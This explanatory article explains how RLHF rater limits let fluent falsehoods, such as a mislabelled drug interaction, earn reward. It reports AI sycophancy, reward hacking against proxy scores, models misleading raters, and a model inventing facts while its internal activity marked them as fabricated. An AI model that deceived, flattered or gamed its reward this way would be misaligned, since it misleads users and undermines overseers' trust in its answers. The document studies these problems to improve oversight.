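# How training on human feedback removes obvious falsehoods without guaranteeing true answers to hard questions

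## Training on human feedback and the meaning of a truthful answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to produce answers that people prefer. People compare answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they will prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method well known in 2022, and several companies have since used versions of it to train chat assistants.

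RLHF improves the qualities of an answer that people can judge. People judge tone, relevance and obvious mistakes fairly well, but many false statements look just like true ones to anyone without the right training or the time to look them up. RLHF's effect on those statements is much less clear.

"A leap year has 366 days" is an easily checked statement. A typical rater (a person who compares or scores answers for training) can tell whether it is true from common knowledge, the supplied text or a short search.

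A patient might ask whether clarithromycin, an antibiotic, raises blood levels of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. It does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) label *ZOCOR (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, revised in August 2023, lists clarithromycin as a strong inhibitor of CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down simvastatin. Taking the two together increases the body's exposure to simvastatin and the risk of muscle damage. The label rules out the combination and includes an instruction to suspend simvastatin if the patient cannot avoid clarithromycin.

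| Question | True answer | Fluent false answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many days does a leap year have? | 366. | 365. |
| Does clarithromycin raise blood levels of simvastatin? | Yes. It blocks an enzyme that breaks simvastatin down, so simvastatin builds up and can damage muscle. Patients should not take the two together. | No. Clarithromycin acts on bacteria and simvastatin acts on a liver enzyme, so neither drug changes the level of the other. Patients can take both at their usual doses. |

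The false answer about clarithromycin reads like a pharmacy leaflet, and its opening is true, since the two drugs do have different targets. The error begins at the word "so". A pharmacist would catch it, and so would a rater who read the label, but a rater with a few minutes per answer and no reason for suspicion may well miss it. For that rater, the answer is a hard-to-check statement, meaning one the rater cannot settle with the time, knowledge and sources available.

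### What a model learns before human feedback

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France and getting back more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because in the training text one quiz question usually follows another. The model may well have learned that the capital is Paris, but pretraining has not taught it to give that answer when asked.

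A base model repeats some falsehoods because it learns to predict text written by people, which contains common misconceptions. Other falsehoods have a less obvious origin and would remain even if every sentence in the training text were true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, adding that it should respond only if it knew. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

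Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur across millions of documents, so a model learns them thoroughly. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't work out one that was missing from its training data. It can still write a well-formed sentence giving a date, but 364 of the 365 possible dates would be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound. Suppose someone classified statements as valid whenever the base model gave them more than a certain probability, and tested this classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The model's rate of false statements will be at least about twice the classifier's error rate, provided that wrong answers far outnumber right ones and that the model's probabilities are sound in a sense explained below. On birthdays missing from the training text, the classifier can do little better than chance, so its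 error rate is close to one half and nearly every birthday the model gives for those people will be wrong.

As a rule of thumb, the bound implies that the share of false answers about arbitrary facts of this kind should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once matters because it helps estimate how many facts are missing from the text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

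Clarithromycin and simvastatin are both common drugs, and the training data of a large model today probably describes their interaction many times. The pair represents rarer combinations that appear in one document or none. The bound also does not make such errors permanent. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, so training after the base-model stage could in principle remove the problem.

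### The three stages of RLHF

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a base model. They observed that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three stages.

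Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model was trained to imitate them. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the contractors. This stage turns a model that continues text into one that answers prompts, but the model learns the look of a good answer more reliably than the judgement behind it. Verma trained a model on examples in which an expert searched, found the results thin and searched again. Given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

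For each of about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking shows which answer the rater preferred in every possible pair, so ranking four answers produces six comparisons and ranking nine produces 36. The reward model was trained on these comparisons to give any answer to a prompt a single score, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer.

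The third stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted far from its behaviour after the first stage, because a model trained to raise its score can find answers that score well without being better. Developers can repeat the second and third stages, collecting new comparisons on the improved model's answers.

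In the third stage, a reward model scores the answers in place of the raters, and its only information about their preferences comes from the comparisons. At OpenAI, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion, and InstructGPT also did better on OpenAI's tests of truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues note that the training aimed at the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

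During such training, answers can become less accurate without the score falling. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the right one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The rewards came from programs rather than human raters, so the run isn't evidence about human judgement in particular, but it illustrates a hazard of optimising against any proxy for correctness. Verma considers learned proxies especially weak at shaping correctness, though good at shaping taste.

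In 2026 developers commonly mix human preference with other signals. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which every stage combines a preference score from another language model with tool-use tasks and programmed checks for things such as format and length. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model and no new human labels. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without RLHF, because a program could check the answer to every training prompt.

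### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and helpfulness

Training can improve one of a language model's honesty, accuracy and reliability without changing another, so the three need to be distinguished, even though people use "honest", "accurate" and "reliable" almost interchangeably about a person.

An answer is truthful if what it says about the world is true, regardless of what the model itself represents as true. If the model says that clarithromycin leaves simvastatin levels unchanged, the answer is untruthful because the claim is false, whatever led the model to make it.

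A model is honest if it says what it believes, to the extent that "belief" is the right word. If a model had wrongly learned that two drugs don't interact, and said so, it would be honest but untruthful. It would be dishonest if it represented the interaction as real but denied it because the user seemed to want both drugs. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to infer a model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead.

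Developers can now partly check whether a model's statements match its beliefs. For Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, Anthropic used a test called MASK, which elicits the model's belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure from a user or its instructions. MASK still relies on the model's own statements to identify the belief. Anthropic also ran a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and found cases where the model invented facts while its internal activity represented them as fabrications. Most of those transcripts came from an early version of the model, and monitoring systems had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

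Calibration is whether confidence matches accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration therefore describes a large set of answers, not a single one. It also doesn't guarantee that answers are true. A model that gave each of the 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday would be perfectly calibrated, but almost any date it named would be wrong. The bound on base models depends on calibration in this sense. Ordinary pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, and a calibrated model will generate falsehoods about facts it never learned. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

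Helpfulness is whether an answer serves what the user is trying to do. Ouyang and colleagues measured it mainly by asking raters which answer they preferred, so in practice it is close to approval, a person's judgement that an answer is good. Helpfulness can conflict with truthfulness. Someone with two prescriptions would find it convenient to hear that they can start both tonight, even if that were false. When the aims conflicted, OpenAI put helpfulness first in the comparisons used to train the reward model, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation behind the published results.

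### Hallucination, and where the answer lies

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model produces, often with unwarranted confidence. The invented birthdays and the false answer about clarithromycin are both hallucinations. The definition doesn't depend on what the model believes.

Ouyang and colleagues used "hallucination" more narrowly, to mean made-up information in closed-domain tasks. In a closed-domain task, such as summarising a letter or finding the date in a contract, the answer depends only on the supplied text, whereas in an open-domain task it depends on the world outside the prompt. Under this narrower usage, even a true fact counts as a hallucination if a summary adds it, because the summary is judged against the original text.

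Raters usually catch closed-domain errors more easily because they have everything they need in front of them, although most people would miss errors about a long enough contract. Open-domain questions range in difficulty from the leap year question to the drug interaction question. They were also more common in InstructGPT's comparison data, where open question answering made up 12.4% of the prompts, against 8.7% for summarisation, extraction and closed question answering combined. Nearly half the prompts asked for free generation, such as stories, where truth often isn't at issue.

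Anthropic measures "input hallucination", in which a model misrepresents files, tool outputs or earlier messages, separately from factual errors. It measures factual errors with a "closed-book" test, in which the model answers open-domain questions without being able to search. On this test, Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and its hallucination rate was also 6% higher. Both can rise at once because a model can also decline to answer, and a model that declines less often can give more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

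### What the reward can know about truth

The reward in RLHF reflects truth only as far as the human judgements behind it do. Raters who read that a leap year has 365 days will mark the answer down, the reward model will learn to score it low, and training should make such answers rare. Raters who cannot tell which answer about clarithromycin is false will choose on other grounds, perhaps confidence or convenience, and the reward model will learn to score answers on those grounds. The false answer may then score as well as the true one, or better. The reward model might still carry over a preference for accuracy from questions that raters could check, since it too began as a pretrained model and has absorbed a good deal of pharmacology. If it doesn't, the comparisons on the hard question won't correct it. This would explain why the research literature seems divided, since the same model can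 become more truthful on some questions while learning to give plausible but false answers to others. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that human feedback made models more truthful on several tests, but also a warning that optimising against an imperfect reward model may favour plausible answers that satisfy people without being faithful.

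## Collecting comparisons: which false statements raters catch

Raters can penalise only the errors they notice, and how many they notice depends heavily on how the developer organises their work. The detection rate is the probability that a rater recognises a given false statement as false. It depends on the statement, the rater and the working conditions. A rater with ten minutes and a search engine may catch an error they would miss with two minutes and no search engine.

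Before collecting comparisons, a developer has to choose raters, tell them what to prioritize, set a time limit and decide which sources they may consult. The developer also has to decide whether raters may answer "cannot tell" and whether to ask about correctness separately from preference.

### Who rates

Developers can recruit crowdworkers online cheaply and in large numbers, and crowdworkers resemble the public that will use the model. A small team of contractors costs more, but its members can learn long instructions and ask about unclear cases. OpenAI hired such a team for InstructGPT and screened applicants partly on how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers.

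Specialists cost the most. A pharmacist who catches the error about clarithromycin would be little better than anyone else on tax law, so a developer who wants expert judgement on all topics needs many kinds of expert and a way to send each question to the right one. Expertise can also be narrower than a job title suggests. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, a study of AI-written research reports, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models to check a report on how such models retrieve documents. Both subjects belong to the same small field, but crossing from one to the other often made checking slower and less accurate. Senior academics were often less attuned to fine detail than PhD students who were still reading the latest papers.

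### What raters put first

OpenAI put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explained that the evaluation order reflected their actual priorities, but that putting helpfulness second in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a user.

The evaluation instructions defined a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. They gave the claim that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison as an example of a clear falsehood, and most raters could reject it at once. The instructions also let raters prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful, unless the question came from a high-stakes area such as medicine or law.

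Instructions can reasonably put helpfulness first, because users come with a task and strictly putting truth first can reward answers that say very little. But a rater may then knowingly prefer a useful answer that contains a false sentence, and the reward model learns that the false sentence was acceptable. The order of priorities matters less for statements that are hard to check. A rater who wrongly believes that clarithromycin does not affect simvastatin levels will choose the false answer under either set of instructions, because it looks both more helpful and more truthful.

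### How long they have, and what they may consult

Short time limits let raters make more comparisons. Rating four answers to each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts would take 11,000 hours at five minutes per answer, and 132,000 hours at an hour per answer. Even an hour may not be enough, because Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult claim in a research report could take hours to settle, and that one report could contain hundreds of claims.

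Actual time limits are usually far shorter. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of answers for a list of errors. They reported median earnings of more than £13 an hour, which implies that workers typically spent less than three minutes on both answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave their raters three to ten minutes.

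Some developers may prefer raters to work from memory, which is faster and shows how an answer will strike a user who doesn't check. But the comparisons then record what raters already believe, including their misconceptions. Allowing raters to search lets them correct those misconceptions, though it takes longer, and permission alone doesn't make people search. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the crowdworkers still missed most of the factual errors, as described below. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied people using a chatbot to look for information and found that, with fact-checking tools available, some always checked and others never did. Paid raters have more reason to check than ordinary users, particularly if the developer requires a link to a source with every judgement.

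### "Cannot tell", and a separate label for correctness

When a rater cannot tell which of two answers is true and picks one anyway, the resulting comparison looks the same as an informed one. OpenAI encouraged its contractors to record a tie when answers seemed similar in quality, but a tie means that the answers are about equally good, not that the rater couldn't tell which was false. A "cannot tell" option keeps some guesses out of the data and shows which questions need a specialist.

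The button has two drawbacks. Raters can press it to save effort, and if the developer discards those comparisons, the reward model gets no correction on the questions where it needs it. The button also helps only when raters realise that they don't know. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' main study could mark a claim as inconclusive, but they reported high confidence in their verdicts, many of which were wrong.

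If raters separately label each answer as correct or incorrect, a developer can distinguish a rater who overlooked an error from one who saw it and preferred the answer anyway. A preference alone mixes accuracy with tone, length and usefulness, and nobody can separate them afterwards. OpenAI's contractors recorded whether an answer contained made-up information, but OpenAI trained its reward model on their rankings.

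Looking for errors also changes raters' overall judgement. Hosking and colleagues collected quality scores from people who had just checked answers against a list of errors and from people who had not. The first group's scores followed the errors more closely. This is a good reason to ask about correctness before asking for a preference, although the check can't help with errors the rater misses, and it doubled the payment for each pair from £0.30 to £0.60.

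### What agreement between raters can show

Developers often judge the quality of comparisons by how often raters agree. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group, who had neither produced training data nor gone through the screening, agreed about 77% of the time. Random choices between two answers would produce 50% agreement, so the raters were responding to something in the answers.

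Raters can agree with each other without picking the true answer. Suppose one of two answers is true, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.73, the agreement rate among InstructGPT's raters, when p is about 0.84 or 0.16. Raters would therefore agree equally often whether 84% of them picked the true answer or 84% picked the false one, so the agreement rate alone can't show which they favored. Neither figure describes InstructGPT's raters, because real comparisons mix many kinds of question, some of them matters of taste.

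Adding raters doesn't solve the problem either, because a majority vote removes scattered mistakes but strengthens any mistake that most raters share. If each of five raters independently has a 16% chance of picking the true answer, a majority will pick it only about 3% of the time.

Raters can also agree because one defers to another. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often went along with the first, which could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. And when an error is rare or rarely noticed, two raters can agree by both leaving the box empty. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Their crowdworkers reached 0.94 on whether an answer had refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Hosking and colleagues considered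 both figures good, though checking facts was plainly harder.

### What crowdworkers missed

Hosking and colleagues set out to learn what a single quality score contains. They took news articles to summarise, products to describe and how-to questions, and collected answers from four language models of 2023 along with reference answers written by people. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained any of ten types of error:

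- harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, and claims to do things a chatbot cannot do
- repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, and wrong format or length
- irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction

Another group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever grounds they thought important. This produced 4,440 annotations of 900 answers.

A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten types had a measurable effect, and refusal had the largest. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered the score, but much less. The other four types occurred in under 1% of answers, so the experiment provided little evidence about them.

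People may care less about factual errors than about refusals, or they may not have noticed the errors. The regression can't fully separate these explanations. Its error labels also came from crowdworkers, and if they missed many real errors, the regression would underestimate the effect of an error even among people who cared a great deal about accuracy.

To see whether crowdworkers judged each type of error separately, Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different prompt. A summary of the wrong article is irrelevant, but its facts are no less accurate. The crowdworkers still marked these answers as containing more factual errors. Apparently, they decided the answer was bad and then found fault with everything about it. They were paying attention, since they scored the misplaced answer below the one shown alongside it more than 97% of the time.

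A follow-up experiment tested the effect of tone. Hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers produced 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups reported these rates of factual error:

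| Style of the answers | Crowdworkers' rate | Researchers' rate | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers counted at least as many errors in the authoritative answers as in the ordinary ones, but crowdworkers reported half as many in the authoritative answers. The cautious answers contained fewer errors than the ordinary ones, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers reported more in them. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

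The last column of the table, calculated by simple division, gives a rough upper limit on the detection rate, because it assumes that every error the crowdworkers reported was real, and some probably were not. The researchers' figures rest on about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between 4.3% and 20.3% is much too large for that. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

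These numbers come from models that are now three years old. Current models make fewer blatant mistakes, so the remaining errors are probably harder to catch, which would lower the detection rate. But the crowdworkers had very little time, and a careful team with a smaller workload should do better.

### What specialists missed

The obvious remedy is to use more knowledgeable raters, and Huang and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering, each with a peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area. Each student proposed six research questions. AI agents searched the literature and wrote a report on each question, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The students then labelled about 40 claims per report, knowing that some were hidden tests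 they had to pass to be paid in full.

Huang and colleagues made the false test claims by altering real sentences from the reports to introduce a realistic error, such as attributing a finding to the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification so that a narrow result became a general one. The true test claims were narrow statements that the cited source clearly supported. When Huang and colleagues later revealed the test claims, the students confirmed 99.3% of the intended labels.

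Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

This is only slightly better than tossing a coin, and much worse than marking every claim "unsupported" without reading it. That would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 test claims were false. The specialists scored lower because they read the claims and accepted many of the false ones.

A score of 60.8% means the specialists labelled 87 claims correctly, so they caught between 53% and 73% of the 120 planted errors. The lower figure (64 errors) assumes they recognised all 23 true claims, and the higher (87 errors) assumes they wrongly rejected them all. Their detection rate was probably towards the lower end, since it would be odd for specialists to reject every well-supported statement in their own field.

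The 60.8% figure also doesn't measure how accurately they would label an ordinary report. Among the other claims in the test set, which the researchers had selected to favour important and doubtful ones, 27% were unsupported. A specialist who accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones would label about 87% of such claims correctly, which looks respectable, but would still miss nearly half the false ones. For training, the detection rate matters more than overall accuracy, because a false statement loses reward only when someone catches it.

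The specialists did much better when they reviewed evidence that AI agents had collected. An agent checked each claim, and where it disagreed with the current label, it gave its verdict and reasons. The specialist then decided whether those reasons were stronger than the existing ones. Over three such audits, each with a more capable agent, accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. By the end, the specialists must have caught at least 89% of the planted errors.

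The specialists judged the agents' answers rather than simply copying them. The first agent was right on about 73% of the test claims. When it was right and the specialist had been wrong, the specialist changed to the correct label on 32 of 40 claims. When the agent was wrong and the specialist had been right, the specialist kept the correct label on 19 of 23. On the remaining 16 claims that the agent got wrong, the specialist had also been wrong, and the audit corrected none of them. The main weakness of reopening a question only when the person and the agent disagree is that a false statement that fools both stays in the data as true.

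Part of the improvement may also have come from taking a second look. The three audits increased the specialists' working time by about half, with the extra time concentrated on disputed claims, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of this time from that of the agents' evidence. Even so, it suggests that people who struggle to find an error on their own can often recognise it once someone shows them the evidence.

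### What raters reward when they miss an error

A rater who misses an error still has to prefer one of the answers, and the likely grounds include how assertive and how long each answer is. In Hosking and colleagues' data, how assertive an answer seemed had a correlation of 0.68 with its quality score, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Longer answers also scored better, until they began to repeat themselves. These findings don't prove that raters were making a mistake, because a good answer may well be confident and thorough. But both qualities are easy to see and imitate, and a false answer can have them as easily as a true one.

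Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that RLHF itself makes answers more assertive. At a given quality score, the RLHF-trained Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Command, a Cohere model trained on preference scores by a different method. They rightly called this evidence preliminary, since the two models differed in many other ways. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

A friendly manner has a similar effect on trust. In a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Yazan and colleagues found that warmth made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Both studies observed users, not paid raters, but a rater judging a medical answer outside their field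 is in much the same position.

Raters can also reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing comparisons and found that matching the user's views was one of the features that best predicted which answer a rater would prefer. They then wrote pairs of answers to users who held a common misconception, with one answer correcting it and the other defending it persuasively. Raters, who were not allowed to consult outside sources, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

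People may even rate a misleading conversation above an accurate one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for it or against it. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against. If a developer had used those ratings as training data, the misleading conversations would have received higher rewards.

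Sycophancy in the usual sense can't be the whole explanation, because Costello and colleagues chose theories participants were unsure about. Participants may have rewarded the model for offering striking new material, or for not contradicting a suspicion they already half held. Unlike in ordinary rating work, each person also saw only one side, and someone who could compare both conversations might have judged them differently. Participants accepted corrections afterwards, which fits the finding that specialists could recognise errors once they had seen the evidence.

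In the clarithromycin example, both answers are confident and both give reasons, but only the false one brings welcome news.

### Estimating the detection rate

A developer can measure detection rates as Huang and colleagues did, by hiding statements already known to be true or false among the raters' ordinary work. The planted errors should resemble the ones the model really makes. The developer should count them separately for each kind of question, since an average over leap years and drug interactions would not describe how well raters catch errors about either. The test should also include true statements, because otherwise a rater who rejects everything would appear to have perfect detection. With 100 planted errors of one kind and a detection rate near 20%, the measurement would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points, which is good enough for most decisions.

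Nobody has published such a measurement for the two questions in this example, but the experiments above allow a reasonable guess. Almost every adult knows that a leap year has 366 days, so only raters who have stopped paying attention will let "365" pass. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers recognised a plainly misplaced answer about 97% of the time, and raters should catch the leap year error about as often.

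The same crowdworkers are a useful guide to how often a non-specialist with a few minutes would catch the false answer about clarithromycin. They caught at most 21% of factual errors in ordinary answers and 9% in authoritative ones. The rate could be higher here because the drug label is easy to find, so almost any rater who searched for the two names together would discover the interaction. A rater who sees the true and false answers side by side will also notice that they contradict each other, which is a strong reason to search. That reason is absent when both answers contain the same error. A fair estimate is that a hurried non-specialist would catch the false answer about 20% of the time, though anything from 10% to 40% would be unsurprising.

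| False answer | Rater and conditions | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A leap year has 365 days | Any attentive adult | 97% |
| Clarithromycin doesn't affect simvastatin | Non-specialist with a few minutes, free to search | 20% |
| Clarithromycin doesn't affect simvastatin | Non-specialist who must cite a source | 80% |
| Clarithromycin doesn't affect simvastatin | Pharmacist | 95% |

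The last two rows are less certain than the first two. The estimate for pharmacists is well above the 53% to 73% that specialists achieved in Huang and colleagues' study, because this interaction is standard professional knowledge and the errors planted in that study were subtle alterations to research findings. For a rarer pair of drugs, a pharmacist working from memory might do no better than those specialists.

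## Turning comparisons into a penalty on false statements

A comparison records which answer a rater chose, but not how much better that answer was. The reward model turns these choices into scores with a method that statisticians also use to rank chess players from their wins and losses. The penalty for a false answer then depends on how often raters choose the true answer over it.

### From choices to rewards

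*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human preferences. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The reward model trains on the question, the two answers and the choice.

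The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that raters' choices depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, written θ, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss:

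loss(θ) = −average of ln σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

Here x is the prompt, w is the answer the rater preferred (the winner), l is the other answer (the loser), and r(x, w) and r(x, l) are the scores the reward model gives them. The average runs over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.05 to the loss if the winner scores 3 points above the loser, but 3.05 if it scores 3 points below.

Ouyang and colleagues first averaged over the comparisons within each prompt, so a prompt with 36 comparisons counted no more than one with six. They also dropped ties, so when a rater marked a true and a false answer as equally good, that judgement had no effect on the reward.

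Suppose that many raters compare a true and a false answer to the same question, and a share P of them prefer the true one. Write Δ for the reward gap, the true answer's score minus the false answer's. The average loss on this question is

−P ln σ(Δ) − (1 − P) ln σ(−Δ)

The slope of this expression as Δ changes is σ(Δ) − P, so the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) equals P. Solving for Δ gives the gap that a perfectly fitted reward model would assign:

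Δ = ln(P / (1 − P))

The gap is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the true statement. If three quarters of them do, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they split evenly, the gap is zero, even when the facts are plain to an expert.

Only the gap between two scores is meaningful, because adding 10 points to every score would leave every predicted choice unchanged. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the answers its contractors wrote averaged 0.

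### How missed errors shrink the gap

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A rater compares a true answer with a false one. With probability q, the detection rate, the rater notices the error and chooses the true answer. Otherwise the rater goes by how the answers sound and chooses the false one with probability b. Let b be 0.6, because the false answer sounds a little surer of itself. Then

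P = q + (1 − q)(1 − b)

On an easy question, where nine in ten raters spot the error (q = 0.9), P is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. The reward gap is ln(0.94/0.06) = +2.75, which is a heavy penalty on the false answer. On a hard question, where one in ten raters spots the error (q = 0.1), P is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The gap is then ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16, so the false answer gets a slightly higher reward than the true one.

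The gap changes sign where P is one half. Setting the formula for P equal to 0.5 and solving for q gives the break-even detection rate:

q = (b − 0.5) / b

With b at 0.6, the break-even detection rate is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If raters who miss the error choose at random, b is 0.5 and any detection favours the true answer. If they choose the false answer 80% of the time, the break-even rate rises to 37.5%. It can't exceed 50%, so in this example the true answer always earns more once most raters notice the error.

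An assertive tone in a false answer makes raters less likely to notice the error, as Hosking and colleagues found, and probably makes those who miss it more likely to choose that answer over the true one.

A hurried non-specialist would catch the false answer about clarithromycin an estimated 20% of the time, just above the break-even rate. The plausible range of 10% to 40% includes rates both below and above break-even, so we can't say with confidence whether comparisons from such raters would teach a reward model to favour the true answer.

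A few expert raters can be enough to make the true answer earn more than the false one. Because P rises in proportion to q, a mixed group's effect depends on its average detection rate, as long as b is the same for every rater. If ordinary raters catch the error 10% of the time and pharmacists 95%, one pharmacist among every twelve raters brings the average to just over 17%. The true answer then earns slightly more, but a gap that small would do little to make the false answer rarer.

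### Optimising against the reward

With no other constraint, the ideal result of reinforcement learning would be a model that always gives the single highest-scoring answer, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. In practice, the text loses variety and fluency. The penalty for drifting from the starting model guards against this, and training tries to maximise

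average reward − (1/λ) × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. A larger λ weakens the KL penalty, so training moves the model further towards high-reward answers.

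The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(λ r(y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can show that this solution is the best one by rearranging the formula to express r(y) in terms of π₀(y) and the solution's probabilities, and substituting the result into the objective. The objective becomes a constant minus 1/λ times the divergence between π and the solution, so it is largest when π and the solution are identical.

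Korbak and colleagues read the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, in which the starting model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. On this reading, training reweights the answers the model already gives.

If a question has only one true and one false answer, the formula reduces to a rule about odds:

odds of the false answer after training = odds before × e^(−λΔ)

Suppose the starting model gives the false answer 30% of the time, so the odds are 0.3/0.7. The table shows the results for several detection rates, with b still at 0.6.

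| Detection rate | Raters preferring the true answer | Reward gap | False answers at λ = 1 | False answers at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (easy question) | 94% | +2.75 | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 88% | +1.99 | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 64% | +0.58 | 19.4% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 52% | +0.08 | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| 17% (break-even) | 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10% (hard question) | 46% | −0.16 | 33.5% | 40.9% |

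Training almost eliminates the false answer to the easy question but makes the false answer to the hard one more common, even though the raters' habits, the reward model and the training pressure are the same for both. A developer who tested the model mostly on easy questions would see a large improvement in truthfulness.

The symbol β has opposite meanings in two of the original papers. Ouyang and colleagues multiply the penalty by β, so their β is 1/λ and a larger value means gentler training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) divides the penalty by β, so its β is λ and a larger value means stronger training.

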